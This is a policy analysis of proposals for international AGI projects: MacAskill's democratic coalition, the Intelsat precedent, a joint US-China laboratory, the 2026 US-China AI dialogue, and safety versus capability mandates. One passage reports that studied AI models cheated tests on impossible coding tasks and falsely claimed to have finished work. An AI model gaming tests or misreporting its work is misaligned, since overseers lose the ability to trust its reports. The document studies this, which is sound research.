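| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half split equally between countries and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most matters alone, as these need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to set on its values, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights. The United States could block any of them, because the other holders could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

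Forethought says the main idea of the series is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix weakens that influence by leaving out the condition about founders, so that a two-thirds vote is enough. Companies' shares carry no votes, and the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing may not either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If companies then bought 12 of the remaining 23 per cent, only 78 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States' 52 per cent would be exactly two-thirds of that. The United States could then make every major decision by itself, unless the treaty fixed its share of the vote at 52 per cent.

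The draft also does not limit how much one later buyer may hold. If China bought the whole 23 per cent, it would outvote the eight allied founders combined. The founders could refuse it membership, but only by a major decision.

### What the coalition would control

Members would need approval from MacAskill's project to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors would also check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the compute limit as algorithms improved. The limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, so the project would leave companies far more freedom, which fits a separate Forethought note that argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities.

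The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough for the developers to slow down or stop at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months.

The cost of that lead is very uncertain. Forethought's plan assumes that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. Extending the Oxford blueprint's projection at the same rate of growth gives just under $40 billion in 2030, about a twenty-fifth of Forethought's $1 trillion. A run ten times larger would then cost just under $400 billion, which a coalition could probably afford, whereas it probably couldn't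 afford $10 trillion.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably stayed below the compute limit and did not attack members. They could then buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

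### Locks on the laboratory

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. Half of them would be in the United States, partly because the US government would insist on it and partly because electricity there is relatively cheap. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that using the weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

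The plan doesn't specify whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the world's most advanced AI project. If several governments had to agree, the United States might have time to disconnect the switches on its territory. The encryption rule also has a gap, because six of the eight allies could satisfy it without the United States. The United States would probably demand a veto, which would still leave the allies protected. Either way, splitting the weights would protect stored copies better than a running model, which needs usable weights.

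### The satellite precedent

MacAskill calls his project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes Intelsat's history. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. The government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries.

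In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements under which COMSAT would manage the network and outside companies would compete to build it. Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because it included Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

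New members could dilute the founders' votes by up to 17 per cent, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so the United States could block any decision. (A proportional cut of 17 per cent would reduce the American share from 60.1 per cent to 49.9, so one of the reported figures is probably slightly off.) For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which it could not get without some European support. If members still had not agreed after 60 days on budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites themselves, it needed only another 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members agreed unanimously on most things.

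Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after the agreements and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for favourable terms at the start. Talks began in 1969, and definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from COMSAT and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after years of competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables.

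Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN or ITER for a laboratory with exclusive rights. Its interim agreements ruled out regional systems, and it kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. But it kept that position partly because nobody else could easily build a network. European governments considered building a rival but found they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union was free to launch its own network and did so in 1971. China already trains advanced models, so an AI coalition could not count on the same head start.

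Hadshar and MacAskill point out other differences between AGI and Intelsat. AGI matters far more to armed forces than Intelsat's satellites did, since they had built their own classified ones. Even then, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain military technology. Governments also know less about AI than they knew about satellites and telephones in 1964. But the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, whereas it needed little foreign technology for satellites. Allies could therefore bargain for better terms, though negotiations might take longer.

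A promise to renegotiate may work less well for AI than it did in 1964. European governments accepted poor terms then because they expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. If AGI gives its owner as much power as he fears, the United States could be much stronger when those talks begin. Forethought acknowledges in its report that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to make this trade. The allies would do better to secure their rights in the first agreement.

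### Why a coalition

MacAskill tentatively considers a coalition of democracies the best option that governments might realistically accept. He compares it with three others.

| Alternative | What the coalition does better | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy and is likelier to share benefits | Slower and more bureaucratic, with more people to keep secrets |
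| Regulated private companies | Can prevent a race, leaving time to deal with risks, and may be more secure | Concentrates power and may reduce innovation |
| A UN-led project | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China |

The risk that one country could rule the world matters most in this comparison. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), also by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains how this could happen. The first project to build AGI would decide whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, in what they call an intelligence explosion, the project might automate the economy, raise an army and stop everyone else from catching up. Its board would in effect become a world government. A company is less likely to reach this position because its own government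 could intervene first.

They draw several tentative conclusions. Votes should not depend on current population, since a country might multiply its citizens, perhaps by creating digital ones, to gain more power. The first arrangement should be temporary, because people will design a better one with AGI's help. Democracies should run it. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

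They favor a coalition over a global democracy partly because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth adds only one more. But the United States alone has more than 300 million people, so by this count a purely American democratic project would be nearly as good as a coalition. Their stronger argument is that member governments would check one another. If one turned authoritarian, the others could resist it, and each would have demanded safeguards on joining for fear of being dominated.

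### Getting Washington to agree

MacAskill expects other democracies to form a bloc, then bargain with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and priority access to chips and chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold those machines, sell them to China, ban their own citizens from American AI projects or close their markets. He even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

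MacAskill recognises that such threats seem far-fetched between allies, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever got it first could disempower them. He thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders share that belief, but that they probably won't. The plan is therefore useful mainly if political opinion changes suddenly.

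In another note in Forethought's series, he proposes an international convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, would decide whether AI had crossed them. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month when that happened and invite other countries to help draft treaties. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates. The treaties would cover subjects including new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and limits on AI itself.

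One treaty the convention might produce would move further AI development into a joint international laboratory. A month is very little time to negotiate such a treaty, since even Intelsat's interim agreements took two years. Governments would therefore have to negotiate most of the text before the threshold is reached, and MacAskill expects a fixed event would encourage them to prepare. The United States could also pause without losing its lead only if it were more than a month ahead. The series expresses uncertainty about whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

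### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, make China an equal partner from the start. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston. Their argument has six steps:

1. A country that alone had transformative AI could dominate the other militarily, so coming second might mean annihilation in a war.
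2. The race is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can.
3. Both countries would therefore be better off getting the technology at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power.
4. They cannot simply agree to do without it. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicines, inventions and wealth it might have produced.
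5. Sharing is possible because a model is computer code, which the leader can copy for the other side at almost no cost.
6. A bare promise to share would not be credible, since either government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If both instead ran the best laboratory in the world, each would know that it was at the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. Each country would contribute staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory and help it build the largest stock of computing power in the world. It would stay ahead of outsiders by offering the best pay, colleagues and equipment. It would make two versions of each base model, one adapted to each country's politics and values.

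They would also divide inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, about equally. A government with one ten-thousandth as much inference compute as another could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the model, so sharing the model would do little to maintain the balance of power.

Goldstein and Salib argue for founding the laboratory but leave out almost everything a founding clause would need. They do not specify a site, a budget, an opening date or a rule for settling disagreements between its two owners. They also do not explain how the Chinese state and the shareholders of an American company would jointly own it.

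### The premises that carry the argument

Whether a government prefers sharing to racing depends on how likely it thinks it is to win and how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning at 100, sharing at 60 and losing at minus 100. Racing is then better on average only if the chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If losing only meant being poorer and weaker than the rival, and the government valued that at 20, a chance above 50 per cent would be enough. A government that is confident of its lead, or doubts that AI will be decisive, may reasonably refuse to share.

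American officials sound confident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both countries are confident in their own prospects, rightly or not, neither will want to share.

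The argument also depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead of every secret project, which is harder than Goldstein and Salib suggest. Each government would receive the laboratory's models and could try to improve them in private, so a secret project would start from the frontier. Researchers would also take home methods. A modest secret effort might then be enough to gain an advantage, and the credibility problem in step 6 would return. The two governments would need inspections of large data centres, which Goldstein and Salib do not mention. But reliable inspections would also make a promise to share models more credible, which would make a joint laboratory less necessary.

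Another problem is that a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave their competitors in both countries free to keep developing AI with private money that neither government directs.

Splitting the computing power may be the hardest term to accept. By the Oxford blueprint's chip counts, dividing all the computing power in the two countries equally would move the equivalent of about 424,000 H100 chips from the American side to the Chinese side, nearly two-fifths of the American stock. The transfer would probably be smaller, because not all of these chips run finished models. Goldstein and Salib could answer that the sharing might apply only to new chips. Even so, the United States would be giving up an existing advantage in exchange for parity.

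The claim that disarmament is a "nonstarter" assumes that governments must accept or reject frontier AI as a whole. If a treaty could forbid the most dangerous abilities and allow the rest, as Forethought hopes, much of the civilian benefit would remain. Someone who expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable would also reject the claim, because they would consider the lost benefits small compared with the risk.

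### China inside or outside

A coalition without China might cause the race it is supposed to end. The Chinese government would see nine countries pool their chips, pay for much larger training runs and give the United States a majority. MacAskill concedes that a coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, a large lead would be especially dangerous because it would give China a motive to attack before the coalition finished.

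MacAskill's first answer is that China would be welcome as a non-founding member, and that if it stayed out it would still receive benefits for respecting the compute limit. Those benefits look small compared with what China would give up. It has about a sixth of the world's population, so its share of the 10 per cent reserve would be a little under 1 per cent of the equity. It could buy more equity by joining, but the United States would control the organisation. MacAskill's second answer is that a long lead would give the project time to be careful. That would help make the project's own systems safer, but it would not reassure Beijing.

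Including China would reduce the motive to race but make secrets harder to keep. Goldstein and Salib note that Silicon Valley researchers spread ideas at parties, to their employers' annoyance, and argue that such leaks between the United States and China would be useful because the aim is equal progress. This answers the worry that China would learn American methods, provided the United States has already accepted parity. But a third party might still steal them, and a laboratory with two governments, two security services and the best models in the world would be an exceptional target.

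Allied projects have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that in any multilateral project it might be impossible to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Hadshar and MacAskill had suggested giving full technical access only to a few founders, perhaps just the Five Eyes. The later plan has nine founders with data centres spread among them, so it relies much more on encryption and very strong security.

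### The rest of the world

Both designs concentrate power, though in different hands. Goldstein and Salib want to stop either superpower from dominating the other, but they don't discuss what the two might do together to everyone else. India, Brazil or the European Union would have no seat and no promised share, and would face two governments with the most capable AI and a common interest in keeping it to themselves. Rivalry might restrain the two governments, since each could offer outsiders access to win their support, but the agreement doesn't require that restraint.

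MacAskill would give outsiders more, including equity, access to models and promises about their sovereignty. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI. His proposed constraints on the AI itself include a rule against loyalty to any single country or person.

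The plan's weak point is enforcement. If the project became as powerful as he and Hadshar think possible, no outsider could make it keep its promises, and only the founders would have kill switches and pieces of the weights. Giving a few neutral states a part of the key would make the promises more believable but the project somewhat less secure. Belfield's proposed partnership of the United States with allies and companies, which also draws on Intelsat, would likewise need to reassure the countries left outside.

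### What the two governments are discussing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself.

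The dialogue covers the risks and benefits of AI. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom notes that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

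Bessent added to the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Of these topics, exchanging test methods is the closest to joint research.

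Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Bessent described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two countries were due to hold another round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese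 newspaper United Daily News.

None of the published agendas includes joint development of AI. The experts who spoke to VOA in October did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. McGuire thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead. Bessent called on American laboratories to keep that lead, which he described as the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models.

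On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The laboratory Goldstein and Salib propose would instead require the United States to give China about half of the computing power that runs the shared models.

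## Safety research or capability development

A treaty could give a joint laboratory a safety mandate, limiting it to research on making AI systems reliable, understood and controllable, or a capability mandate, letting it build systems at or beyond the frontier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes an institution of each kind, the AI Safety Project and the Frontier AI Collaborative, and finds serious problems with both.

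### The Safety Project and the Collaborative

The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers and engineers a large amount of computing power and let them study companies' models. Safety research is a public good, so companies may spend too little on it. A prestigious institution might also attract people who would otherwise work on something else. The project would publish its safety results but could license commercially useful inventions to its members.

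Ho and colleagues worry that the project would take safety researchers away from the companies, where they can work beside the people who build the systems. They suggest dual appointments as a remedy. Companies might also refuse access, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them, and even someone who can only query the model may be able to train an imitation on its answers. Researchers can test for dangerous behaviour without the weights, through an online interface. Interpretability research does need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest models. Ho and colleagues leave open whether such a project would be the best way to make AI safer.

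The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and supply them to countries that companies serve badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. A more ambitious version would let governments use its systems if they accepted strict regulation, and would also use them to repair security flaws or detect misuse elsewhere.

Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would be good value as development aid, since many countries lack the education and infrastructure to use advanced AI. A worse problem with the ambitious version is that a system powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would itself be exceptionally dangerous if misused, and a broad coalition would have to control it without letting the technology spread.

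They expected the Collaborative to do safety research too, and thought it could become a leading Safety Project with more money. A Safety Project could also easily become a developer, because it would already have most of the engineers, computing power and knowledge it needed.

### Where the plans belong

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four possible objectives for a "CERN for AI": supplying computing power for any large research project, applying AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, studying AI safety, or training frontier models.

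| Objective | Closest plans |
|---|---|
| Shared resources for research | MAIRI |
| Public goods | The EU's RAISE pilot |
| AI safety | The AI Safety Project; Bengio's network of defensive laboratories |
| Frontier models | MAGIC, JAISL, CIGI's laboratory, CFG's laboratory, the Oxford blueprint, Airbus for AI, MacAskill's coalition, OpenSeek and Belfield's partnership |
| Unclear | GUARD; the agency in the compute cap treaty |

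The table omits MIRI's agreement because it creates no laboratory. Most of the other proposals, including some that their designers present as safety projects, involve building frontier models. Hausenloy and colleagues call MAGIC "safety-focused", but its core mandate is to build the most powerful models "as safely as possible". Bengio's network has a defensive purpose but would also have to work near the frontier.

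The choice of objective also affects how much harm a captured laboratory could do. Sastry and colleagues warn that in the worst case, centralising AI could help an oppressive government monopolise it. A government that seized a frontier laboratory would get the world's most powerful systems, but it would gain much less from seizing a safety laboratory with small models.

### Reasons to build frontier models

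Some failures matter only once people trust a model with difficult work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheating and false claims seem to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. A laboratory would need access to capable models to study this behaviour but would not have to build them.

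Small models can also be a poor guide to larger ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares how often attacks succeed against open models of different sizes. Larger models were safer in Google's Gemma family but less safe in several others, including Llama and Qwen. *aiXamine* (2026), using different tests, found a more favourable effect of size in all three families and suggests that a model must reach a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. It also found that a developer's training choices matter more than size alone. Researchers with only small models could therefore struggle to predict even whether a larger one would be safer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that some trends reverse as models grow.

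Building frontier models may also help a laboratory to recruit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect exclusive resources and advanced research to attract talented people to MAGIC. Exclusivity also gives governments a reason to prefer a laboratory that builds frontier models. Such a laboratory can reserve access to its models for members, whereas a country that contributed nothing can use any results a safety laboratory publishes. This is a strong political argument for a capability mandate, but it does little to show whether the laboratory would make AI safer.

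### Reasons to study other people's models

If researchers can develop safety methods on small models and apply them to large ones, a safety laboratory does not need a frontier model for most of its work. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring frontier companies to release small "analog" models for outsiders to study, argues that methods transfer reliably. Its evidence includes experiments with steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour in a chosen way. Researchers learned the vectors on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and applied them to much larger ones. Across seven behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the transferred vectors usually performed within 5 to 10 per cent of vectors made for the larger model.

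That evidence is encouraging but does not cover frontier models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that most comparable studies use only two to five model sizes or mix unrelated model families, and that many stop at 70 billion parameters. A method that works on a known failure may transfer well to larger models even while failures that first appear in those models remain undiscovered.

The other reason not to build frontier systems is that the laboratory could become one more competitor in a race. MIRI's proposal has no development laboratory for related reasons, and critics of MAGIC's exemption doubt that any institution could build such systems safely. Sastry and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which members increase their investments gradually and each step depends on what the others have contributed. The more a country invested, the less likely it would be to have a secret project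 of the same size. A member worried about safety could also withhold its next payment. This might ease a race among members, but it would not restrain a developer in a country that stayed out.

### When AI does the safety research

The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how much safety research an AI system could do. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information. Five copies worked on each failure at once for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, wrote code and shared results. Each experiment trained a model of about two to seven billion parameters for roughly half an hour on one H200 chip.

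The copies could see their scores but not the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model's answers as training data. A separate monitor read their code before each experiment. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the copies had never optimised for. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

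For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

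These results suggest that safety research needs highly capable models more to do the research than to be studied. A safety laboratory could rent an AI researcher through an online interface and have it experiment on small open models. The main experiments all used Opus 4.8, so they give little indication of how well a much weaker model would do as the researcher. If the best AI researchers keep improving, a laboratory without access to them could fall behind companies that have access. The supplier could also withdraw the service, as the bridge powers fear.

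A smaller experiment gives more support to a capability mandate. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which Epoch AI's index rates as slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. An outside laboratory could not have done this with the public model, because the work required a version from before most of Anthropic's safety training. The joint laboratory could obtain such versions only if the treaty guaranteed access to models during development or if the laboratory trained its own.

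The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could go badly wrong where researchers lack such measures, even if the AI doesn't intend to sabotage it. Someone must decide what imperfect tests imply about a powerful system and combine the evidence into one judgement. People make systematic errors at this, and AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss.

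Suppose each of ten tests has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if the tests fail independently, but still 30 per cent if they all have the same blind spot. Copies of one AI model might easily design tests with a shared blind spot.

Such a mistake would be most dangerous at a laboratory with a capability mandate, which would use the assessment to decide whether to train its next model. A safety laboratory would be under less pressure to reach a favourable answer, though companies could still rely on its mistaken findings. The safety laboratory would do well to leave easily measured failures to automated researchers and have its own staff concentrate on these harder judgements.

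### Whether safety and capability can be separated

A safety mandate may not prevent a laboratory from making AI more powerful, because safety research might do so too. The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that its techniques for building safer, smaller models could also strengthen the largest ones.

Safety research has advanced capabilities before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the preferred ones. The method improved both safety and performance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that scores on many safety tests closely track capability, so a laboratory could report progress on safety when it had only trained a stronger model.

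Safety research is easier to separate from capability development in some areas than in others. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rival countries might work together, asking whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

| Area | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computation a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw |
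| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Governments may shape the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as shared chips and research software | The same tools can help to build stronger systems |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Tests for biological or nuclear risks can reveal national security information |

They judged verification and protocols less difficult than the other two. A country learns little about building a better model from a method that proves how much computation it used. The United States shared some comparable technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s by explaining the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Researchers could reduce the risk of hidden flaws by publishing their verification tools and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

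A laboratory that included both the United States and China could therefore begin with verification, which would help governments enforce a compute cap. It would not solve alignment, where the overlap with capability research is greatest. The methods in the Anthropic study improved safety without much measured effect on general ability, so the results of alignment research can be fairly separate from capability gains. But the study's automated researchers could also search for methods that made models more capable if they were given different tests to optimise.

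### Forethought's selective limits

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a third approach, in which the joint project would have a monopoly only on training that is both above a compute threshold and aimed at particular dangerous abilities. Most other plans for a monopoly would cover all training above the threshold. The most important of these abilities is automating AI research or chip design, which could set off an intelligence explosion. Others include the ability to engineer pathogens.

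Companies could still train other large models. Under a strict version of the rules, they would need permission from the project, which would give it to trusted companies that accepted oversight. A looser version would require no permission but would ban building any large model that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

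Governments would also pay for abilities that help society cope with rapid change. Forethought's examples include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy suitable systems, or have the joint project build them. Forethought expects companies to accept this more readily than a general ban. It also expects outside countries to have less reason to race if they can use many advanced systems. A country might benefit when its rival has AI that is good at finding acceptable treaties.

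A reader of the proposal objected that it would be hard to define clearly which AI can do AI research. Forethought compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work without listing every possible fraud. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because courts usually deal with fraud after it has happened, while this rule would have to prevent a model from being built. Opus 4.8 can already propose, program and run machine learning experiments. If that counts as meaningful automation, the rule would cover the next generation of ordinary commercial models. Otherwise, the drafters would need some measure of how much more automation is too much.

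Helpful abilities can be hard to separate from dangerous ones, as forecasting shows. A system that predicts the results of experiments would let researchers skip those likely to fail. Chen and colleagues suggest building one to speed up safety research, but it would be just as useful for capability research. A model that only explains ethical arguments or teaches officials about AI overlaps less with dangerous abilities, although a company might still train it further to do research. Forethought acknowledges this risk and the risk of leaving a harmful ability off the list. In its summary of the series, it is uncertain whether selective limits are technically feasible.

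The limits would also restrict some safety work. An AI that can automate alignment research can automate other AI research, so companies would need the project's permission to develop a better automated safety researcher, and under the looser version they could not develop one at all. The project could keep that ability for itself and let outside scientists use it under supervision. This would give the joint laboratory an advantage in safety research, but the laboratory would also have to hold the ability that Forethought considers most dangerous. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* accepts that concentration of power partly so the project can favour uses with less military or economic value and ban the most dangerous ones.

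### Two mandate clauses and their loopholes

The following clause is an illustration of a capability mandate. No published plan contains it.

> The Laboratory shall develop general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the frontier for the benefit of all Members. It shall not begin training a more capable system until the Safety Board has found its existing systems safe. Members shall have equal access to every system the Laboratory releases.

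The laboratory could get around the second sentence by continuing to train an old model instead of starting a new one, or by giving the old model better tools or more computing time for each answer. A tighter clause would define capability by regular tests and require approval whenever a system passed a set level, however it got there. Even then, the word "safe" would remain a problem, because the Board would probably rely on the laboratory's own evidence, and the safety of existing systems is weak evidence about a stronger one.

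The last sentence of the clause promises equal access only to systems that the laboratory releases. The laboratory could keep its best model for internal use, or quietly let the host government use it, without breaking that promise. The clause should cover every use of a system, including use by the laboratory's own staff.

A safety mandate might have this illustrative wording:

> The Laboratory shall conduct research only to make AI systems reliable, understood and controllable. It shall not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train any model, including further training of models that others supply. It shall publish its results unless the Council finds that publication would be dangerous.

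Almost any work on a new architecture could satisfy the first sentence, since its designers could sincerely say that they wanted a more controllable system. It would be better to ask about likely effects as well as purpose. Outside reviewers could estimate how much a project might increase capability before it began, though they would disagree about many projects.

The compute limit has gaps too. The laboratory could train a small model on a frontier model's answers and so benefit from computation done by others. The treaty could forbid this, as the Anthropic study did, and let monitors inspect the code. A limit on training also does not cover running a finished model, so thousands of automated researchers could work on capability methods without using any of the allowance. The publication rule creates another loophole, because a member's company could apply a published method to a much larger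 model while the laboratory complied with its mandate.

A limit on hardware would be harder to evade. CERN's founders named the accelerators they intended to build, but an AI cluster can be used for either safety research or capability development, so its size matters more than its stated purpose. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation required, a laboratory with 1,000 H100 chips would need 28 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But 1,000 H200s could run up to 48,000 half-hour experiments a day like those in the Anthropic study, not counting the computing needed for tests and for the automated researcher.

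Some safety research would need more hardware than this limit allows. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. The treaty could let members raise the limit by a two-thirds vote, the majority CERN's Convention required for supplementary programmes. The limit would have to cover rented computing power as well as the laboratory's own chips. A government that wanted to turn the laboratory into a frontier developer would then have to ask the other members for a much larger cluster.

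## The role of private AI companies

A joint laboratory that builds frontier AI needs advanced chips, large data centres and people who have trained frontier models, all of which companies already have. Governments could compel companies to provide these or pay for them, but two proposals would instead give companies incentives to join. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes early access to the best chips, and Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, proposes a share of the laboratory's revenue.

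### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies. The companies could include Nvidia, TSMC and ASML from the chip industry, as well as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield finished the paper in September 2024, and the Future of Life Institute, which had funded it, published it in July 2025.

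Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads it, subcontractors come from several allied countries, and each ally belongs to one of three tiers, depending partly on what it pays. The tiers reflect how much technology a country receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets access. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

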